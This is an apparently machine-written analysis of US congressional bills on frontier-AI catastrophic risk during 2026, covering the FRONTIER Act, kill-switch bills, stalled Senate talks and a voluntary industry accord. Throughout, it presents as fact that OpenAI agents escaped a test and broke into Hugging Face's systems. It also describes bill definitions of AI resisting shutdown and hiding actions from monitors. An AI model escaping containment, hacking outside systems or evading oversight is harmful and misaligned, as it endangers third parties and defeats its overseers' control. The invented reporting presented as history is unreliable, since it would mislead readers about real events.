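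The sequence could easily stop on 4 March. To issue an order, the secretary must conclude that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that the danger is present or impending. A break-in at a few servers might not meet this threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this limit under the heading "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events" and notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A smaller developer would have no verifier to refer the matter to the secretary, who would depend on the developer's own report.

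The FRONTIER Act would therefore have required that the government be told of the Hugging Face breach within days, but only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have made OpenAI submit the models to government testers beforehand. A committee could have combined the two bills.

### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors and control over their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets of the restriction.

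This is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would replace the state rules it removes with federal ones on the same subjects. States could no longer write their own rules on those subjects, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and sue developers that broke the law.

The timing favoured developers, however. The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For much of that year, California could not enforce its disclosure rules and no federal framework would be due. The word "new" is also unclear. California could argue that its 2025 law imposes nothing new, although the sponsors' summary shows they meant to displace it.

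The White House had little reason to like the terms either. The sponsors offered only partial preemption and an under secretary with power to write rules, and both conflicted with the White House's March framework.

### Referral and support

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September. Neither committee appears to have held a hearing or markup.

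Support grew slowly after Obernolte introduced the bill with five cosponsors. By 18 November it had 11, from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). KOSA had 75 in the Senate, which has less than a quarter as many members as the House. Subramanyam, an original cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one "that can actually pass this Congress".

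The bill also had little time, since Obernolte introduced it shortly before the August recess. Its text still had drafting errors that a markup would normally fix. Several provisions refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered.

### Two narrower bills

Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* argued that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, and the department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous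 Activity*. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed Moran as the only sponsor and the referral to Energy and Commerce as the latest step. The bill was not bipartisan because it had no Democratic cosponsor, though reporting alone was probably the easiest of these duties for both parties to accept. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes an even milder bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, that would make reporting voluntary.

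Four weeks later Moran joined Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules for the bill's shutdown requirement, and companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", compared with three under the FRONTIER Act. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

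A government order under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have no expiry date. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the request would be denied if the department did not answer within five days. An appeals court could review the order, but no hearing would come first. These safeguards are much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, although the bar for acting is lower and the response could be quicker.

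The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, which leaves a gap because the Hugging Face breach began in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way. The published text has a drafting date of 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors probably wrote the exception without that case in mind, though they could have closed the gap with one sentence.

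The Kill Switch Act does not preempt state AI laws, so its text avoided the dispute that divided Obernolte's supporters from Trahan's. "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year," Lieu said on 6 August, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Solender reported that in September Lieu was still promoting the bill while privately suggesting that Democrats set up a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. There is no sign of committee action on the bill, and by mid-November Crowell & Moring listed it among Lieu's plans for the next Congress.

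### Trahan's rewrite

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved, and submit that work to audits. By the end of November, Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

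The change to preemption would remove much of what Obernolte had won. In July his office had promoted the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under the rewrite, a developer would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter ones in California or New York.

Trahan's position had improved, since her party would control the House agenda from January. But Democrats would hold 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump would still be able to veto a bill. A version without Republican support could pass the House but go no further. The rewrite may therefore have been an opening position in negotiations. It left the leading House bill without an agreed text just as the lame-duck session offered a last chance to attach it to other legislation.

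### The House record and the case against Cruz

These bills stalled without a markup in the House, where Cruz could not have kept them off a committee's schedule. This is strong evidence against the claim that one Senate chair was the obstacle. The FRONTIER Act is the best test of that claim because it included preemption, which Cruz had wanted from the start, and his known reason for holding back a testing bill applied much less to it.

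The comparison is limited because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill waited more than a year and the FRONTIER Act only four months, much of that in recess. House members may also have put less work into bills they expected to die in the Senate. Cruz's control of the Commerce Committee would have been one reason to expect that, so he could have influenced the House without taking any action.

A broader explanation, that committee chairs and House leaders influenced which bills advanced, is better supported. As a committee chair, Mast could schedule his own chip bill, but neither Obernolte nor Trahan led Energy and Commerce, and Johnson had barred AI bills from the floor until after the election. But this influence doesn't explain the divisions among Democrats. Lieu opposed the June draft on its merits, and Trahan reopened the July bill's central compromise in November, though no Republican leader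 forced her to.

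## The Senate talks, the White House accord and the election, September to December 2026

While the House bills waited in committee, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating a Senate bill on catastrophic risk. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described it as the most likely route to action that year. Cruz and Thune were the two Republicans with the most control over AI bills in the Senate, since Cruz could schedule a markup and Thune could give a bill floor time.

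### What changed the mood

In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave members of Congress a real incident to cite instead of forecasts. In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products threatened human existence, and the heads of leading developers asked for more oversight. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out. On 3 September the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI also issued a statement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these a "warning shot".

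The alarm had less effect on Senate Republicans as a group. Mollenkamp and Behrmann (2026) reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* that the party's senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

### What Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating

Aides said Thune and Klobuchar were building on the AI bill that the Commerce Committee had approved in 2024. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with them on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators published no text, so the known terms come from unnamed aides and others close to the talks who spoke to Reuters. Stan (2026) summarised these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

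The bill would have imposed a duty of care on the developers of the most capable models, then Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, though the senators had not settled how much power the federal government would get in return.

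Under these terms, if a company was about to release a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus, the secretary could ask what the company had done to prevent that. If the answer was inadequate, the government could stop the release, and the company could sue.

A duty of care sets a goal and lets the company choose how to meet it, which suits a technology that changes faster than any list of required tests. But whether a company has met the duty depends on what counts as reasonable, and for some dangers, such as a model escaping human control, there is little established practice to compare the company with. If officials could read only the documents a company prepared, they would have trouble proving it had been careless.

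Klobuchar and other Democrats therefore cared a great deal about who would run the safety tests, and Stan identified this as the main dispute in the talks. Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans wanted industry to have a large role in any federal standard. Tillis suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, in something like a "Manhattan Project", and said Congress could then put some of their rules into law.

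Cruz also wanted a role for "independent judges", as he told the Senate later in the month. He may have meant that the government should have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. In the draft Reuters described, the government would act first and the company would then go to court. If a company releases a dangerous model during a lawsuit, the release may be impossible to undo, especially if the company publishes the weights. But mistakenly blocking a safe model could cost the company months of sales. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had tried to limit both risks with a temporary order and a quick hearing.

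### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September Gold reported that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But Cantwell had posted on X the day before about her concerns with the talks, and by 11 September Semafor was reporting disagreements over how far the bill should go.

Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the committee that would mark up the bill but was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. In a floor speech on 15 September, she asked for strong federal standards with independent testing. Cruz could get a bill through the committee without her because Republicans held a majority on it. On the floor, he needed at least seven Democrats to end debate even if every Republican supported him, and her opposition would have made them harder to win over.

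Klobuchar may also have been willing to accept more than most of her party. On 30 September, the Senate voted on a Republican bill, which the House had passed 417 to 3, asking state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the new energy infrastructure they need. It received 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Klobuchar was one of only four Democrats to vote for it. Schumer objected that "not a single company has to comply with it". An AI bill with voluntary testing would probably have met the same objection, so Cruz needed more than Klobuchar's agreement to be sure of 60 votes.

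Republican leaders were not confident either. On 15 September, Thune said that he and Klobuchar had the "right approach", but wondered whether it would get "any traction" with everything else going on. John Barrasso of Wyoming, his deputy, did not expect a solution to reach a vote. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup but still needed bipartisan agreement. He had cancelled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

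By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold. Cruz said he was frustrated that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". The senators had started with a shared aim, but they had not agreed on who would test the models, how strictly, or what the states would lose in return.

### Trump's posts and Johnson's refusal

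Trump rejected the idea of a law while the senators were still negotiating. In a post on 14 September, he called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and compared it with the investigations of his ties to Russia and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also claimed that Chinese President Xi Jinping had just promised not to stand in AI's way, and complained that Google was looking to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

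A reasonable answer to his question about the companies is that a developer slowing down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, so it can sensibly ask for a rule that binds them all.

In another post that day, which described a strong president as the only guardrail AI needed, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He was partly right, since his administration had used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's models. But export controls don't require a developer to test a model or report an escape. Hawley welcomed the testing that the administration was arranging informally and wanted a law to "firm it up" so that it would continue.

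Outsiders could not easily judge that informal testing because its framework was confidential. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. They praised the administration's efforts but argued that a system for reviewing frontier models had to be public. Members of Congress who wanted to see how voluntary testing worked before passing a law had little public evidence to judge it by.

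On 15 September Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wanted to. He also ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying that America would lose its edge to China. That was a good objection to the ban that Sanders and Casar had proposed, but it didn't apply to bills on testing, reporting or shutdown controls, which would let development continue. His refusal to take up AI legislation before the recess weakened the Senate talks, because senators had less reason to make painful concessions for a bill that the House would not consider for at least six weeks.

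Some Republicans disagreed with the President. Tillis, who was retiring, objected to the word "hoax", though he still wanted the industry to lead. People on both the left and the right also saw AI as a threat to ordinary people. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, where Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act.

### The rival bills

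Several other senators offered proposals that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills to advance. The table shows the main Senate proposals of the autumn, including one that Warner brought to the floor at the end of September.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage known by 4 December 2026 |
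|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws | Negotiations; no published text |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Unanimous consent blocked, 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders; Casar in the House | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced |
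| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim | Create a safety board with access to models before release | Unanimous consent blocked, 29 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | No committee action |

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. His bill would require a way to shut down an advanced model but let the company decide when to do so.

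Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription tools, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the House's AI Kill Switch Act, would address much of that objection. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

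Paul chaired the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, but he could stop the bill without a chair's powers because any senator can refuse unanimous consent. The reports mention no dispute over state laws. Kennedy's bill gave the government no power over the switch, and he was a Republican asking a Republican Senate to pass it. Kennedy could have asked Thune for floor time instead, but Thune was working on a different bill.

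The Sanders–Casar bill went much further than any of the bipartisan proposals. According to Crowell & Moring, its definition of superintelligence covers abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secure systems without permission and continuing to run after a person tries to shut the system down. Some frontier models arguably had at least one of these abilities already, so the ban could apply to current products, depending on how many of the criteria a model had to meet. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, was also planning one to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards existed.

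Hawley's planned liability bill would also raise criminal penalties. At his hearing on 30 September he rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies and any role for them in writing the rules, saying "No, no, no," according to MeriTalk. Developers wanted antitrust protection, among other things, so the Republican senator most committed to mandatory testing was unwilling to make a concession that might have made a deal easier.

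Liability has an advantage over testing because the government doesn't need to know in advance how a model will fail. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for the failure itself. But liability is better suited to another Hugging Face breach than to mass casualties, since no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and those harmed might not be alive to sue.

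### 29 September 2026

Warner tried to pass his own bill on the day that Cruz and Klobuchar's standstill became public. He had already introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. Under that bill, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, in areas that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This definition could cover a dangerous model built with little computing power, but a company might not know whether the bill applied until it had tested its model.

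The September bill came from three Democrats, Warner, Schatz and Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

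On the Senate floor, Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and asked for unanimous consent to pass it. He said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Schatz asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock-market launches would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Kim supported the bill as one part of a broader approach.

Cruz objected. He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that Congress needed to deal with state laws at the same time. He also cited the race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

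The complaint about haste was partly fair. Warner's bill had no number yet, no Republican sponsor and no committee hearing, and a bill giving a new board power over a major industry deserved more scrutiny than unanimous consent provides. But scrutiny of any of the proposals depended largely on Cruz, whose committee had held the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill for exactly a year without a known hearing or markup, and who was negotiating his own draft in private.

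His objection to the board's authority was closer to the disagreement that had stalled the talks. Cruz accepted that the government might need to block some models, but he wanted stronger outside checks on the officials making that decision. Warner wanted an expert board that could set rules and see models before release. The waiting time was a smaller problem. Trump's voluntary order already allowed up to 30 days of testing, so a compromise between 30 and 45 days was easy to imagine.

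Warner's side also had not settled which agency should do the work. His July bill gave it to the National Security Agency, and his September bill gave it to Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal had chosen the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security for their shutdown orders. Each agency had some relevant expertise, but every new choice brought different officials and congressional committees into the negotiation. Trahan argued for Commerce because its work would be "out in the open" instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus".

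Trump, members of his cabinet and Johnson had lunch with technology executives at the White House that day. Johnson said afterwards that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but did not commit to a bill. He praised a statement of principles in which the industry promised internal controls and several layers of review. When a reporter asked Trump why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

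Later that day the White House released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Huang of Nvidia. According to AP, its measures included having internal and external auditors assess safety. The signatories agreed that each company was responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that it might make sense to put the steps into law over time.

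Compliance with the accord was voluntary. A company could ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law, and nobody gained the power to stop a release. The accord may have made legislation less urgent for Johnson, who could point to it as evidence that the industry was acting. It could also help a future bill, because companies that had publicly accepted outside auditors would find it harder to call an audit requirement unworkable. The accord did not cause the Senate standstill, which Cruz and Klobuchar had acknowledged before Trump and the executives met.

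Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate had passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. He expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Schatz wanted senators to return early if an AI catastrophe happened in the meantime, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

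### The election

Democrats won both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, they would hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, starting in January 2027. The 119th Congress still had two months to run, and Republicans controlled its agenda.

AI mattered to many voters. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

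These numbers are only limited evidence that voters wanted a law on catastrophic risk. The exit-poll question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills counted the same as one who feared losing control of a superintelligent AI. The ballot measures concerned only data centres. Concern that AI is moving too fast is more relevant, but people can hold that view because of jobs, schoolwork or fake images. Congress had a reason to act on AI, but it could satisfy many of these voters without requiring any tests of frontier models.

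The election did bring in members with detailed plans, though they could not vote until January. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, had campaigned for a ban on superintelligence and an independent AI safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat with proposals for federal safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

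Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. Any AI laws those states pass will give both sides more to gain or lose in the dispute over preemption.

### The lame-duck session to 4 December

In November members of both parties launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran and two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and George Whitesides of California, as co-chairs. Its more than two dozen members planned to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system failed or was compromised. They would gather information from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, and brief Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group, so it cannot mark up a bill or bring one to the floor.

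Beyer also released the outline of another proposal with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. On 4 December AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating but that lawmakers had not agreed on which main ideas a final law should include.

In September, Cruz said a markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. The latest public sign from the talks came in late November, when he hoped instead that the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He mentioned bipartisan conversations about the following year, so the effort had not ended. As of 4 December, no markup or published text from his talks with Klobuchar and Thune was known.

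Schumer also had a good reason to wait until January. His spokeswoman said he was working with incoming committee chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" for the new Democratic majority. A bill passed in December would need Cruz's approval, while one introduced in January would go to committees that Democrats controlled. Waiting could improve the text, but the bill would be no more likely to become law because it would still face the filibuster and Trump's veto.

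Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats try to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. This might make a signature more likely, but he acknowledged that it could be hard to do while convincing their own voters that the law addressed their concerns.

A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. But Congress would have to pass a law to impose the pause, which would be much harder than passing a testing requirement.

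### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats also disagreed about which committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create a select committee, which would sit outside the permanent committee system, and withheld his endorsement while he made the case. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, supported a joint committee with the House. Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and had not said where he stood on the idea.

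Hickenlooper had a good argument for a single committee. Bills on frontier AI had gone to the Senate committees on commerce, labour and the judiciary, and to others in the House. None was responsible for the whole subject, and a chair who didn't act could leave part of it untouched. A single committee would give sponsors one place to negotiate and one staff that understood the technology.

But the incoming chairs had reason to resist. Ron Wyden of Oregon, due to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders, expected to lead the HELP Committee, did not immediately endorse the plan. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own authority. Jeffries, set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out such a panel. Cruz told reporters that taking the subject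 away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

A new committee could also cause delay. It would need members, staff and rules, and Congress would have to decide whether it could approve legislation or only recommend it. If it could only recommend, its bills would still have to go through the committees whose delays it was meant to avoid. The resistance came from chairs in both parties, so committee control of AI legislation would probably remain a problem after Cruz was no longer chair.

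### Why these months are the best test

For most of the 119th Congress it was hard to tell why a bill had stalled, because a chair could leave it off the schedule without giving a reason. The failure of the talks in the autumn of 2026 is easier to narrow down. Cruz was negotiating a catastrophic-risk bill and said he wanted to move it, and Thune, who controlled the Senate floor, was helping to write it. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules, and a recent attack had made the danger easier to explain. The main reason the talks failed therefore could not have been a hostile chair or united industry opposition.

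The dates also count against some other explanations. Semafor was reporting disagreements among the negotiators by 11 September, three days before Trump's "hoax" post and more than two weeks before the accord. Trump's opposition to heavy regulation was well known by then and may have limited what Cruz would accept. But the known disputes were about the bill's contents, specifically testing and how much power to take from the states. Democrats had raised the same concerns about earlier proposals.

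Shortage of time explains the lack of progress in September well, but it explains the whole period less well, because senators returned in November and Cruz had named the lame-duck session as the time for a markup. Congress could act quickly then on a bill with enough support. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres, and on 3 December Trump signed a permitting law that appears to be the same measure. The law addressed the complaint about permits in his September post. Leaders were also preparing to add chip limits to the defence bill, using texts that committees had worked on for months.

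The test has limits. Nobody outside the talks can rule out that Cruz said he wanted a deal while insisting on preemption terms he expected Democrats to refuse. Companies had asked for national rules but had not publicly agreed on this bill, so some may have preferred no law to the Democrats' version. The election then changed what each side could gain by waiting, and the Nvidia affair took up much of Congress's attention in November.

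Even so, by September the sponsors had a willing chair and majority leader but still no text that sixty senators would support. They therefore had nothing to mark up in the lame-duck session or to offer the defence bill's negotiators.

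## Was the interest substantive or symbolic?

The failure of the talks doesn't show how badly the bills' sponsors wanted a law. Some members sponsor a bill to get it passed, while others do it to appeal to voters worried about AI, and outsiders may be unable to tell these motives apart for months. Political scientists have studied the difference for fifty years.

### Position-taking and lawmaking

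In the classic account, *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew considered how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about re-election. He argued that they would advertise their names, claim credit for benefits to voters and take positions by saying publicly what voters wanted to hear. A member who backs a bill is rewarded for that position when they announce it. Few voters notice if the bill then dies in committee, so a member who wants only the reward has little reason to do the slow work of passing it.

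Catastrophic risk lends itself to symbolic interest. Nobody can see a disaster that a law prevented, so the law's sponsor would struggle to claim credit, but a speech about rogue AI gets attention the same day.

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014) measures results instead of motives. It scores members by how far the bills they sponsor advance, from introduction through committee action, action beyond committee and passage by one chamber to enactment. Substantive bills count for more than commemorative ones, and the most significant bills count for most. Committee chairs and majority-party members tend to score higher.

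That score can't separate the catastrophic-risk bills from one another. None of them got past introduction, so each would earn its sponsor the same small credit as a comparable bill that the sponsor introduced and then ignored. The sponsors' actions after introduction are more informative.

### Signs of effort

Some steps that show a sponsor is trying to pass a bill are harder than others. Staff can write a letter to congressional leaders in an afternoon. Requesting unanimous consent is also fairly easy, since the senator gets to make the case on the floor even if a colleague objects. Recruiting cosponsors on the right committee takes more work. Redrafting a bill after criticism can drive away allies who liked the old text. Trading something away for votes is hardest, because the sponsor's own supporters have to give it up.

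A companion bill prepares the House and Senate to pass the same text, but it can also be merely symbolic. Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence ban in both chambers, although it had no chance of passing either.

The table applies these signs to the four main bipartisan bills. It leaves out the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose guidelines would be voluntary. The cosponsor figures come from LegisLetter, PolicyRisk and LegiScan, which copy the official record, and from Crowell & Moring. "None known" means neither those sources nor press coverage shows one.

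| Sign | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Grassley whistleblower bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 September 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Cosponsors gained since | 1 | 1 | 6 | Not known |
| Sponsor or cosponsor on the committee of referral | Yes, Blackburn, from March 2026 | Yes, Hawley | Yes, including Obernolte and Trahan | Not known |
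| Companion bill in the other chamber | None known | Yes, from Obernolte and Lieu | None known | None known |
| Hearing on the text | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Redrafted after criticism | None known | None known | Yes | None known |
| Attempt to get a vote | Letter to leaders, September 2026 | Unanimous consent sought, September 2026 | None known | None known |
| Something offered in trade | None known | None known | Yes, limits on state laws | None known |
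| Date of cosponsor count | 22 June 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 18 November 2026 | – |

The FRONTIER Act has the strongest record, even though it is one of the two newest bills. Its sponsors redrafted it, offered a trade and doubled their support in four months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is older and better known, but its record is much weaker. Neither senator sat on the committee that received it, and by June 2026 they had recruited only one colleague who did.

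The signs measure effort, which is only a rough guide to motive, so a low score doesn't prove that a sponsor was posturing. A senator who badly wants a law but sees no chance of one this year will also spend little effort on it, and may introduce a bill mainly to have a text ready for when the chances improve.

### The case that it was mostly signalling

The strongest evidence that the interest was symbolic is how few members of the relevant committees cosponsored the bills. In June 2026, according to LegisLetter, one of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee had cosponsored the testing bill, and one of the 23 members of the HELP Committee had cosponsored the whistleblower bill. That left 14 Republicans on Commerce and 11 on HELP who had not cosponsored their committee's bill.

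Senators can cosponsor a bill with almost no effort or political risk. If few did, either the sponsors didn't press their colleagues or the colleagues refused, which would suggest that the bills had little support.

Only three Republican senators, Grassley, Hawley and Blackburn, had sponsored or cosponsored either bill, and Hawley and Blackburn were on both. The whistleblower bill gained only one cosponsor after its first day, Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin, who joined in October 2025.

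The timing also suggests that the sponsors' interest was symbolic. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both introduced on 23 July 2026, days before the August recess in an election year. Obernolte and Lieu had worked together on a package of AI bills in April, but by July each was leading a different bill. A member who chiefly wanted a law that year would have tried to combine them, because two bills competing for the same few weeks of floor time are each less likely to pass than a single bill.

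Sponsors of some of the most dramatic proposals announced them before they had a bill. Sanders announced his ban on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Senate went home about a week later. New proposals kept coming after members had left to campaign. In October, Cantwell released her framework on the same day that a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Neither could become law before the election, but both could influence the next Congress.

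Kennedy's attempt to force a vote also looks partly like position-taking. After Paul blocked his kill-switch bill for being too open-ended, Kennedy could have narrowed it, but there is no sign that he did. His refusal of Paul's study committee is easier to defend, since a study would not have committed Paul to support the bill.

The nationalisation clause in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also suggests that the interest was symbolic, since a sponsor trying to pass the bill would have had good reason to remove it. But sponsors often keep such clauses to trade away in a markup, and no committee took up this bill.

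### The case that sponsors meant it

Senators take symbolic positions for an audience, but the most important effort of 2026 happened mostly in private. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiated for weeks without publishing a text. The talks got some publicity, but the senators were arguing over details that few voters would ever hear about. One such detail, Reuters reported, was whether the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products. Senators who wanted only to be seen acting could have published a vague bill in early September and left the arguments for later.

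Thune also took a political risk. On 14 September, the day Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Reuters interpreted Trump's remarks that day as an indication that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules.

If everyone expects a veto, members can support a bill without having to live with the result. That may explain a backbencher's support, but it explains Thune's poorly. A majority leader who brings up a bill that his own president opposes has to use days of floor time and divide his party in public, weeks before an election. Thune could have pleased worried voters more easily by praising the companies' voluntary promises, as Johnson did.

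Republicans who resisted Trump over state AI laws had support from governors. After his December 2025 order, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida insisted that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Hawley had no such support when he asked for mandatory federal testing, but he kept asking for a year.

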